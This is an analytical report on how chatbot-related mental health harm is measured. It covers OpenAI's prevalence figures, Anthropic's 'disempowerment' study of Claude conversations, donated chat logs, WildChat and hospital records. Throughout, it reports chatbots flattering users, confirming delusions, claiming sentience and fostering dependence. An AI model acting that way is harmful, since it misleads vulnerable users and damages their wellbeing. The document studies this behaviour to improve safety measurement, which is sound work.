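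If OpenAI's published figures are raw counts of flagged users, its detector must have a much lower false-positive rate than the 99% test. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users would flag more than 1% of all users, and OpenAI reports 0.07% a week for psychosis and mania. On that reading, its false-positive rate for those conditions is at most about 0.07% of users a week. Most of the flags could still be wrong. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users and rightly flagged 0.02%, the total would be 0.07% and fewer than a third of the flags would be correct.

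Prevalence equals the flag rate times precision divided by recall, as in the earlier correction, so a flag rate of 0.07% is compatible with very different true rates. The precision and recall values below are invented.

| Precision | Recall | True share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.023% | 187,000 |
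| 90% | 30% | 0.21% | 1.68 million |

In the second row, the detector makes many mistakes of both kinds and they cancel out. The last two rows differ by a factor of nine. OpenAI's footnote suggests the third row is closer, because it describes accepting false positives to get useful recall. But people who hide their distress, or describe it in ways the detector doesn't recognise, would move the true figure closer to the fourth. OpenAI could rule out most of these possibilities by publishing two percentages.

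### Signals from users and replies from ChatGPT

These rates all count distress signals, so they are a poor measure of cumulative harm. A man who tells ChatGPT that he intends to kill himself, then calls a crisis line at its urging, counts towards the 0.15%. But the rates may miss a user whom the chatbot has gently encouraged in a false belief for two months, because she never writes anything that looks like an emergency. The true rate of cumulative harm could therefore be higher or lower than any figure in OpenAI's table.

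Emotional attachment is the category closest to cumulative harm, since it usually takes time to damage a user's friendships and obligations. But a weekly count can't distinguish a user whose attachment has deepened over months from one who was just as lonely and attached on the first day. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time.

Comparing the user and message rates gives a rough idea of how signals cluster. Suppose the average user sends 25 messages a week (an invented figure) and OpenAI used the same definition of psychosis or mania for both rates. If 0.01% of messages contain a signal and they come from 0.07% of users, those users send an average of about 3.6 such messages a week. If the same messages were scattered at random, they would come from about 0.25% of users. But an average of 3.6 could mean that nearly everyone in the group sends three or four,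 or that nine out of ten send one each and the tenth sends 27. The users sending many such messages are the ones to worry about, and OpenAI published no distribution that would show how many of them there are.

Estimating harm from these signals also requires knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly, but the post gives only relative changes. OpenAI estimates that its 3 October update to GPT-5 made replies that fell short of its standards 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance, compared with the version released on 15 August. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI needed some measure of the old rate to calculate these reductions, but it published neither the old rate nor the new one.

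Clinicians also compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies for mental health, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These reductions use a different baseline from the 65% to 80% reductions, so neither set can be used to confirm the other.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of this agreement. Two people who each called a random half of the replies undesirable would agree 50% of the time, and if each called a random fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. The agreement figures cover only ChatGPT's replies, and the post doesn't report how often clinicians agree that a user is showing signs of psychosis, mania or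 suicidal planning, which is the judgement behind the prevalence estimates.

### Why the test scores moved so much

The largest improvements the post reports are in automated tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%. For suicide and self-harm it rose from 77% to 91%, and for emotional reliance from 50% to 97%.

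OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet replying well, and says the error rates don't represent average traffic. The 27% is therefore not an estimate of how often distressed users were getting good replies in August. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates a new model's improvement. Suppose two equally safe models each fail in 5% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first scores zero and the second scores 95%. OpenAI's test sets are surely less extreme, and ChatGPT very probably did improve, but some of the jump from 27% to 92% may come from how OpenAI chose the cases.

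The tests also changed. In October, the August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 68.8% for the same version. OpenAI had warned in the October document that these new evaluations might evolve. Since the score for an unchanged model moved by 18 points, small changes in OpenAI's published numbers from one report to the next deserve little weight.

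### Headcounts and the demand for a trend

Journalists quickly converted the percentages into headcounts. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied them by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond and 1.2 million whose conversations indicated plans to harm themselves. The multiplication is correct, and it usefully shows that a rate that looks negligible can still describe more people than live in most cities. However, the headcounts look much more solid than the percentages but are just as uncertain. They also tend to be reported without OpenAI's qualifiers. A "potential" indicator of suicidal planning, picked up by a detector with unknown error rates, does not establish that a person has a plan.

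Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and left the company in 2024, called the new figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had published them without rates from earlier months. He was writing in a New York Times essay, quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, partly in response to a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and could soon allow erotic content for adults, and Adler told the company to "Prove it." In a shortened reprint of the essay, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he proposes that OpenAI report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data.

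Adler had also warned that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu sets this remark beside the subtitle of OpenAI's post, which advertises the 65% to 80% improvement. The numbers could still be accurate. OpenAI also published the unflattering estimate that more than a million users a week may be planning suicide, and few companies have disclosed anything comparable. But the improvements are the hardest part of the post for an outsider to check.

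Adler is right that one snapshot can't show whether things were improving, but a series of snapshots would help less than he suggests if it tracked only users' distress signals. The share of users who write about suicide could fall because ChatGPT had become safer, or because distressed people had moved to another chatbot or learned to phrase things to avoid crisis messages. It could rise because more people in trouble had come to trust ChatGPT, which might be good or bad. The rate of poor replies to these users, measured the same way each quarter, would be much better evidence of whether OpenAI's changes were working.

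OpenAI would presumably say in its defence that its tools keep changing, and it warns in the post that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. But whenever it changes a detector, it could fairly easily run the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations and publish both results.

### Comparison with the general population

Many people have mental health problems whether or not they use chatbots. Platformer cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, for the statistic that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy or that OpenAI's detector misses nearly everyone.

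The biggest problem is that the two figures cover different periods. OpenAI's figure is weekly, while a yearly survey counts anyone who had such thoughts at any time in twelve months. If each of those young people had the thoughts during only one week of the year, an average week would include 0.24% of the age group. That share would be 2.4% if the thoughts lasted ten weeks and 12.6% if they never stopped. Similarly, OpenAI's 0.15% a week could mean 0.15% over a year, if the same people showed the signals every week, or as much as 7.8%, if different people did each week.

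The two numbers also measure different behaviour. Everyone in a survey sample is asked directly, but a detector can only pick up what users choose to type. Many people with suicidal thoughts presumably use ChatGPT for homework or recipes in a given week and never mention those thoughts. The survey figure covers serious thoughts, while OpenAI's covers explicit signs of planning or intent, which are rarer. Young Americans also poorly represent ChatGPT's users, who live all over the world and include people of many ages.

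Psychosis is even harder to compare. In a New York Times investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, mental health professionals say OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. They were responding to Altman's remark that serious problems affect "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. The two figures can both be right, because the 5% to 15% covers people with a lasting tendency, while OpenAI's 0.07% covers users who show signs of an emergency in a particular week. If 5% of 800 million users were prone to delusional thinking, that would be 40 million people, and 0.07% of all users, or 560,000, would equal 1.4% of that group.

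The professionals' concern is still reasonable, because it is about who might be harmed in future. For cumulative harm, the people to watch include susceptible people whom an emergency detector would not yet flag, and the weekly rate excludes them by design.

Even comparing ChatGPT users with perfectly matched people who never used it would not show what ChatGPT had caused. If both groups had the same weekly rate of suicidal planning, ChatGPT might have made no difference, or it might have helped some users and harmed an equal number of others. A higher rate among users would be as hard to interpret as the link between chatbot use and isolation.

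### No newer estimate

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year. By early October 2026, more than eleven months later, OpenAI appears not to have released a new estimate of any of the three user rates. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), an April study, still cites the 0.07% figure and describes the scale of the problem as not yet well understood. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), written in June, blames much of this gap in knowledge on the companies' secrecy.

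OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new count of more than 900 million weekly users and describes tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it has no new prevalence figures.

OpenAI's system cards come closer. Before releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI gave it to some users and compared how often the old and new versions replied poorly. It reported only the direction of each change and warned of wide error bars, because poor replies in sensitive situations are rare and the trials were fairly small. In a hypothetical trial with a million users per version, about 700 in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If 5% of them received a poor reply, that would be 35 people. A new model that cut this number by a fifth would reduce it to 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

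The trials with real users and the test conversations also gave conflicting results. On difficult mental health conversations in the test set, GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster version of the model, scored 88.3%, compared with 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5. In the trials, it seemed slightly better than its predecessor, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that result. Both results could be right, because the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, while the trials cover whatever users say.

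Later system cards give less detail about real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that the company saw no increase in undesirable replies about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance in trials with users, but gives no rates. With events this rare, a small trial could miss a substantial increase.

The same card reports scores from simulated conversations, in which an artificial user reacts to what the model says. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 99.9% for mental health, 96.3% for emotional reliance and 91.3% for self-harm. The card first describes the scoring as a check on whether any reply in a conversation breaks the rules, but then as the share of replies that don't, which isn't quite the same. If 3.7% of individual replies about emotional reliance broke the rules, and failures were independent, about two in three conversations with 30 replies would contain at least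 one failure, compared with 3.7% if the score counts whole conversations. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't estimate how often the model fails in real traffic.

OpenAI has published a rate for realistic traffic, with some account of its method, in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It took conversations broadly representative of recent use of an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break its harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. It called the method experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. This rate measures unsafe replies, not distress among users. The method would also measure cumulative harm poorly, because GPT-5.5 wrote only the final reply. The earlier replies came from the older model, so the test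 can't show where GPT-5.5 would have led the conversation over 50 turns.

More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats to help Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, make its simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the companies shared anonymised patterns rather than the conversations. Axios reports no rates from those scans.

With no new estimate available, people have applied the old percentage to newer user counts. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied OpenAI's 0.15% estimate from the previous autumn to 900 million users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week expressing suicidal plans or intent. NPR noted that this figure depends on the user count being accurate, but it depends just as much on the percentage having stayed the same.

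The increase from 1.2 million to 1.35 million comes entirely from applying the same 0.15% rate to 100 million more users. Nobody had measured whether these additional users write about suicide as often as the first 800 million did. If their rate were 0.05% and everyone else's were unchanged, the total would be 1.25 million; if their rate were 0.3%, it would be 1.5 million. The rate among earlier users may also have changed, since OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's default model several times and a different model may lead people to confide more or less. A journalist who needs a current number can report that OpenAI estimated 0.15% in October 2025 and that ChatGPT now has over 900 million weekly users, without multiplying the two.

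## Anthropic's count of severe cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Three months after OpenAI's post, two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two outside co-authors published a much better documented count. Sharma and colleagues give their sample size and dates, the full instructions for their detectors and a partial check of the detectors' accuracy, so outsiders can estimate how far the rates could be from the truth. That is impossible with OpenAI's rates. Sharma and colleagues count conversations rather than users, and they judge both Claude's messages and the user's.

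### What the study means by potential

The study measures "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgements that aren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or act in ways that don't fit their values (action distortion). The authors compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so every appointment has the potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does.

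The detectors rate each type as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case of reality distortion, Claude fails to challenge a doubtful claim once or twice. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts, and the user hardly questions it. In one severe example from the detectors' instructions, a chatbot spends more than 40 messages agreeing with a user that their husband is a covert narcissist who is poisoning them. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play.

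Anthropic's count comes closer to measuring cumulative harm than anything OpenAI counted. The detector is instructed to judge reality distortion by the cumulative effect of the whole conversation, and in most groups of moderate or severe cases, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Value judgment distortion and action distortion mostly stayed at the same level throughout. But a single reply can also be rated severe for reality distortion if the stakes are high enough, and the instructions give the example of a chatbot praising a user's plan to bet their life savings on predicting Bitcoin from the phases of the moon. The severe rate therefore includes some cases that a message-by-message filter could catch.

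The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", mostly distress signals, that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

### From 1.5 million conversations to about 1,140

The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, screened them first. It was instructed to discard clear attempts at misuse and plain tool use, such as debugging code or looking up facts, and to keep uncertain cases. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

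Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each remaining conversation for the three types of distortion and the four amplifying factors. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Software grouped similar cases, and a model wrote a summary of each group. To protect users' privacy, no person read the transcripts.

The table combines the paper's figures with approximate rates from a summary by Anthropic.

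| Type of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as suicidal thoughts or complete isolation. Severe attachment appeared in about one in 1,200.

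A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. With a sample this large, chance variation would only put the rate between about 0.072% and 0.080%. As with OpenAI's figures, the detector's mistakes matter far more than chance.

The signs of actual distortion are things users typed. For reality distortion, a user might say that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, or report ending a relationship because of it. For action distortion, the user had to say they had acted under Claude's influence and regretted it. At the published rates, about 720 conversations showed signs of actual reality distortion and about 270 showed signs of actual action distortion. Many users in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted.

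The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, but neither figure supports the other because they measure different things. OpenAI's is the share of weekly users who show those signs, while the 0.076% is a share of conversations, based on how Claude responded to a belief. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the severe ones were scattered at random, about 0.76% of users would have at least one. If all ten of an affected user's conversations were severe, the share of users would be 0.076%.

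The authors estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe reality distortion. They consider 100 million conservative given ChatGPT's size. But they expect rates to differ substantially between companies, since each model behaves differently and attracts different users. The 76,000 therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for ChatGPT.

### Running a detector only on some topics

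Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5% in the chart on Anthropic's page). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software, which made up about 40% of conversations. Across all conversations, the rate must be between about 0.9%, the rate for action distortion alone, and 1.9%, the sum of the rates for all three types.

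Given this pattern, an operator could raise precision by running a detector only where cases are common. The next table applies the invented detector from earlier, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, to moderate and severe cases together.

| Where the detector runs | Share moderate or severe | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 0.9–1.9% | 14–26% |
| Relationships and lifestyle | 8% | 61% |
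| Healthcare and wellness | 5% | 49% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 18% |
| Software (rate assumed) | 0.1% | 2% |

For severe reality distortion alone, the detector's precision would be about 1.4% on all traffic. If severe cases are as concentrated in relationship conversations as moderate ones are, precision in those conversations would be between 5% and 11%, which is still low.

The table also overstates precision, because it uses the same false-positive rate for every kind of conversation. A harmless conversation about a divorce looks much more like a harmful one than a harmless conversation about a database does. If the detector wrongly flagged 15% of harmless relationship conversations, its precision there would be 34% rather than 61%.

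A topic filter also misses cases. Business and finance has a low rate, but about 26% of conversations touch on it, so it accounts for roughly 4,700 of the moderate or severe cases in the sample. That is between a sixth and a third of the total, although some of these conversations also fall under other topics. In one group of moderate cases, Claude told users they had made breakthroughs in physics or mathematics, and a filter would probably classify many of these conversations as science. The woman with the noise diary makes mostly practical requests, so a filter that checked one message at a time might never send her conversation to the detector.

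A detector could also read only emotional conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) put these at 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations, with companionship and role-play together below 0.5%. If its false-positive rate stayed the same, a detector that read only that 2.9% would raise 97% fewer false flags, but it would miss the physicists altogether.

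### Fifty conversations

To check the severity ratings, one person labelled only 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gives 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as this person in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. The conversations came from English-speaking users who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one of Claude's replies. The researchers included extra conversations that an early version of the detectors had rated severe, because a random selection would have contained almost no severe cases.

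The 96% "within one level" figure counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success, though this is the mistake that could most easily inflate the severe rate. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe. If Opus rated one in ten truly moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up 0.041% of all conversations, more than half of the reported severe rate of 0.076%. A safety team might not mind this confusion much, since a moderate case is still worrying, but it would greatly change the estimate of how common severe cases are.

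Because the study used only one labeller, it can't show how often two careful people would agree on what is severe. In some cases, the transcript may not contain enough information to decide. In the poisoning example, the detector has to treat the user's fear as a delusion based only on the user's account, even though the husband may really be dangerous.

The raters also belong to the same model family as the chatbot under study. Opus 4.5 rated conversations that mostly involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about one in eight involved Opus 4.5 itself. A model may be less likely to notice a fault in a reply that it would have written too, and the study did not test for this.

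Sharma and colleagues report at least one systematic error, in the detector for authority projection. It was meant to find users who treat Claude as their superior, calling it "Master" or "guru". But among the 539 conversations it rated moderate or severe, the second most common of five patterns was the reverse, with the user as master and Claude as servant. A detector that flags very few conversations, here about 0.036% of the total, can still be wrong about a large share of those it flags.

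### How many severe flags could be false

The 50 conversations are too few to measure false-positive rates as low as the ones that matter. Even if all 50 had been harmless and Opus had rated none of them severe, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%, by the 3/*n* rule. As with OpenAI's detector, the flag rate gives a much tighter upper limit, about 0.076% for severe reality distortion.

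Even below that ceiling, most of the flags could be wrong. In the next table, a false flag is any conversation rated severe that a careful reader would rate lower.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of the 1,140 flags that are false | True cases found, as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 150 | 13% | 0.066% |
| 0.025% | 375 | 33% | 0.051% |
| 0.05% | 750 | 66% | 0.026% |
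| 0.07% | 1,050 | 92% | 0.006% |

The screening step makes a low false-flag rate easier to achieve than it looks. The screener discarded 93% of conversations, and Opus read only the remaining 110,233. If 750 of its severe flags were false, it would have wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the conversations it read, many of which were emotional or ambiguous. An error rate of 0.7% on such material would be very good for most detectors, but two thirds of the severe flags would still be false.

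The researchers argue that false positives are rare, but they make this argument only for the detectors that look for signs of actual distortion, which had even less testing. They adjusted the instructions until these detectors agreed with their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples" from the feedback data. They reason that a detector prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they searched that larger dataset for examples.

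The reasoning supports a low false-positive rate, but it doesn't establish high precision in ordinary traffic, where apparent cases are much rarer than in the feedback data. In August 2025, signs of actual reality distortion appeared in about 1% of feedback conversations, roughly 20 times the 0.048% in the December sample. Suppose the detector's false-positive rate is 0.03% in both places. Only about 3% of its flags in the August feedback data would be false, so researchers reviewing them would see hardly any errors. In ordinary traffic, the detector would flag 0.048% of conversations, and 0.03 percentage points of that would be false positives, or about 62% of the flags.

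The false-positive rate could well be lower in ordinary traffic, because more of it is technical work. The screener kept 21.6% of feedback conversations and 7.35% of ordinary ones. If false flags fell in the same proportion, the rate would drop to about 0.01%, and 21% of the flags would be false. Either way, the feedback data would overstate the detector's precision in ordinary traffic.

One result supports the paper's argument, but the paper doesn't use it. The detector for actual value judgment distortion flagged nothing, although Opus had rated about 7,900 conversations moderate or severe for that type. A language model can evidently read thousands of difficult conversations without a false alarm if its instructions require explicit evidence and tell it to answer "unknown" otherwise. But this detector's criteria were unusually strict, since the user had to adopt a value from Claude and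 later disown it. The researchers never found a real example to test it on, so it may also miss every true case.

Reading a few hundred of the severe flags, as Moore and colleagues did with flags from their message detectors, would settle much of this. Anthropic's privacy rules prevent it from reading ordinary conversations, but users who press a feedback button share the text. Reviewers could read the severe flags in that data, calculate the false-positive rate and apply it to ordinary traffic, with a correction for the different mix of conversations. The precision measured on the feedback data would be too high to use for ordinary traffic.

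Until someone does this, the 0.076% is best read as a rough figure that could be several times too high because of false flags. The paper warns against treating its rates as "high-precision estimates".

### Reasons the rates could be too low

Missed cases, by contrast, make the measured rate too low. The researchers tested the screener by running both it and Opus on 5,000 feedback conversations. The screener discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it discarded the same share of severe reality distortion cases in the main sample, the corrected rate would be only slightly higher, at 0.086%.

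However, the 12% may not apply to ordinary traffic, where the screener discarded a much larger share of conversations. Opus was also the standard of comparison, so the test doesn't count cases that both models missed. In the main sample, the screener discarded about 1.39 million conversations, and nobody checked a sample of them. If one in 2,000 of those was severe, there would be nearly 700 more severe cases, and the true rate would be about 0.12% before correcting any other errors. Running Opus on 6,000 of the discarded conversations and finding no severe cases would barely rule that out.

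The case for an undercount is stronger for signs of actual distortion. The detectors count only what users say in the same conversation, so they miss regret that comes later, and users who still believe something false have no reason to express any. Most users in the reality distortion group were still convinced when the conversation ended, and users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these cases.

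The authors conclude that their rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound. That holds only if the detectors missed more cases than they wrongly flagged. Suppose 300 of the 720 flags for reality distortion were false. The true number would exceed 720 only if the detectors had also missed more than 300 cases. That seems likely, given how much explicit evidence the instructions require. For severe potential, which doesn't depend on the user admitting anything, it's much harder to say which error is more common.

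### Harm spread over several conversations

The study treats each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions. If the woman with the noise diary kept everything in one chat, Opus would rate the whole progression together. If she opened a new chat each time, it might rate none of the chats above mild.

Dependence is especially easy to miss this way. Someone who asks Claude to settle every small decision may do so in 30 short conversations a week. The instructions call for signs such as "I can't get through my day without you", but a person can be very dependent without ever typing that. The authors argue that distortions compound, because someone who acts on a false belief may end up in situations that the belief has shaped, and a count of single conversations leaves out that process.

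Counting by user would also make mild ratings more useful. About one conversation in 60 gets a mild rating for reality distortion, which is far too common to justify any action. If these ratings fell at random, a user who has 20 conversations a week would have about a one in 60,000 chance of getting five or more in a given week. A user who reached five would therefore stand out, though often for an innocent reason, such as a lasting interest in astrology or a writing style that the detector misclassifies.

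Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying disempowerment at the level of users, and the paper calls for interviews and analysis across several sessions.

### The rise in the feedback data

The study also reports that the share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between October 2024 and November 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers used 563,612 feedback conversations for this analysis because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time.

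The researchers applied the same detectors to every month, so a change of detector can't explain the rise, as it might in figures a company publishes over time. But the mix of conversations that people rate may have changed. Suppose 1,000 people send feedback in a month, 300 of them to complain about broken code, and 20 of the conversations are worrying. If a better model then cuts the complaints about code to 100, the same 20 worrying conversations make up 2.5% of the feedback instead of 2%.

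This probably happened to some extent. Software's share of the feedback fell, and the proportion of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84%. But this shift can't easily explain the whole increase, because the rate of cases also rose within the topics where they are most common. Even within those topics, the people sending feedback may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss private troubles with Claude. By November 2025, about 4% of feedback conversations showed moderate vulnerability, and the authors doubt that people's lives had become that much harder.

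The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models may have been more prone to validating users' beliefs. But the rise took several months, and a change in the models' behaviour alone should have produced a more abrupt one. The paper doesn't attribute the rise to any single cause.

Anthropic could get a much clearer trend by running the same process on a random sample of ordinary conversations each month and keeping only the counts. It would also need to rate old and new models' replies to the same conversations, to separate changes in Claude from changes in its users.

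## Evidence from donated chats, public chat collections, clinics and surveys

Only OpenAI and Anthropic can draw random samples of ChatGPT and Claude conversations, respectively. Other researchers have used donated chat logs, conversations that users agreed to make public, clinicians' notes, and survey responses. Some of this evidence shows harm in more detail than any company has published, but it is much less reliable for estimating how common the harm is.

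### Logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues found their 19 participants through a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say a chatbot has harmed them. They left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

Five of the researchers read samples of the logs and listed what to label. The team later cut the list from 53 codes to 28, which cover sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), romantic or friendly attachment, self-harm and violence, delusional content, and the user's mental health. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to all 391,562 messages.

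| What the message does | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot repeats back what the user said in summary | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

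More than 70% of chatbot messages showed at least one form of sycophancy, or more than 80% according to the paper's introduction. Nine of the 19 logs contained a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience.

These rates are rough. The researchers checked the model's labels on 560 messages, half flagged and half random, and the model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of them. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters. But its kappa was only 0.08 on the code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

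The researchers also tested whether some kinds of message go with longer conversations. For each message, they predicted how many more would follow, adjusting for how far through the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who already chat for hours may be more likely to turn romantic. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from the logs.

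All 19 logs in the study contain delusions because the researchers excluded those that didn't, and nobody knows how many other users had similar conversations and were unharmed. The table above shows how common a behaviour is among people who came to harm, but a detector's operator needs to know how likely harm is when the behaviour occurs. Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to harm, and a chatbot claims to be sentient to every harmed user and to 5% of the others. Of every 10,000 users, about 501 would see such a claim, and 500 of those would be unharmed.

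Even the rate of suicidal messages is misleading out of context. The 69 confirmed messages are 0.018% of all messages in the logs, or about 0.035% of user messages if users sent half the total. Both figures are below OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for its general traffic. That clearly doesn't mean these 19 people, one of whom died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, were at less risk than the average user. They sent many messages about other things, and Moore's group counted only explicit statements, whereas OpenAI also counted implicit ones.

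Journalists select their cases in much the same way. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), a psychiatrist names two risk factors often present in public accounts of harm: conversations of thousands of messages and a belief that the chatbot is sentient. He also warns that these accounts may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. To learn how much either factor raises the risk, researchers would have to follow people who have it and count how many stay well.

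### Conversations that users made public

Researchers can calculate rates from WildChat, the public collection from which Akpinar's group drew its random sample. Ryan McBain of the American research organisation RAND and his colleagues ran a language-model classifier over 620,699 of its ChatGPT conversations. JAMA Network Open published their paper in August 2026, and epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises it for clinicians.

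The classifier scored each conversation on how central mental health was to it, whether anyone was seeking help, how much clinical language it contained and how severe the distress was. McBain's group then applied two definitions to the same scores. The narrow definition required an identifiable real person to be seeking help for a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations (about 1,300) met it. The broad definition included any mental health content, whoever it concerned, and 4.90% (about 30,400) met it, 23 times as many.

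A request for a short story about a depressed detective could meet the broad definition but not the narrow one. Messages from the woman with the noise diary might meet neither for most of her story, because she asks for help with a note, a table and a place to park. Neither definition covers what the chatbot did or what happened to the user, so both rates measure how often a topic comes up rather than how often harm occurs.

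On 370 conversations labelled by people, the classifier had a recall of 87%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a precision of 67%. These figures imply that about 10% of the 370 conversations were true cases. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 47% if 4.9% of conversations were true cases, and 3.5% if 0.21% were.

The 5% false-positive rate can't apply to the whole collection, because even the broad definition flagged only 4.90% of it. The classifier must wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary WildChat conversations than it did of the 370, perhaps because the 370 included more borderline cases. The size of the difference is unknown, so false positives could be badly inflating the broad rate. The narrow rate is probably even less reliable, since a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would account for nearly half of it.

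WildChat also differs from ordinary use because its users chose to make their conversations public. Someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts, or who believes a neighbour is watching her, would presumably be less willing to share them. WildChat therefore probably underrepresents the conversations that matter most for cumulative harm, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Hospital records

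Clinicians see people whose harm was serious enough to bring them into care. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's electronic records in Tennessee after clinicians there noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Their study appeared in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026.

In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded those unrelated to AI or in which the primary diagnosis didn't include psychosis. Three raters read the remaining notes. According to Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a Russian news report on the study, the search covered more than 578,000 patient encounters, of which 187 remained, involving 73 patients. The raters judged that 28 of these patients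 had "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had worsened their symptoms. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for things like recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

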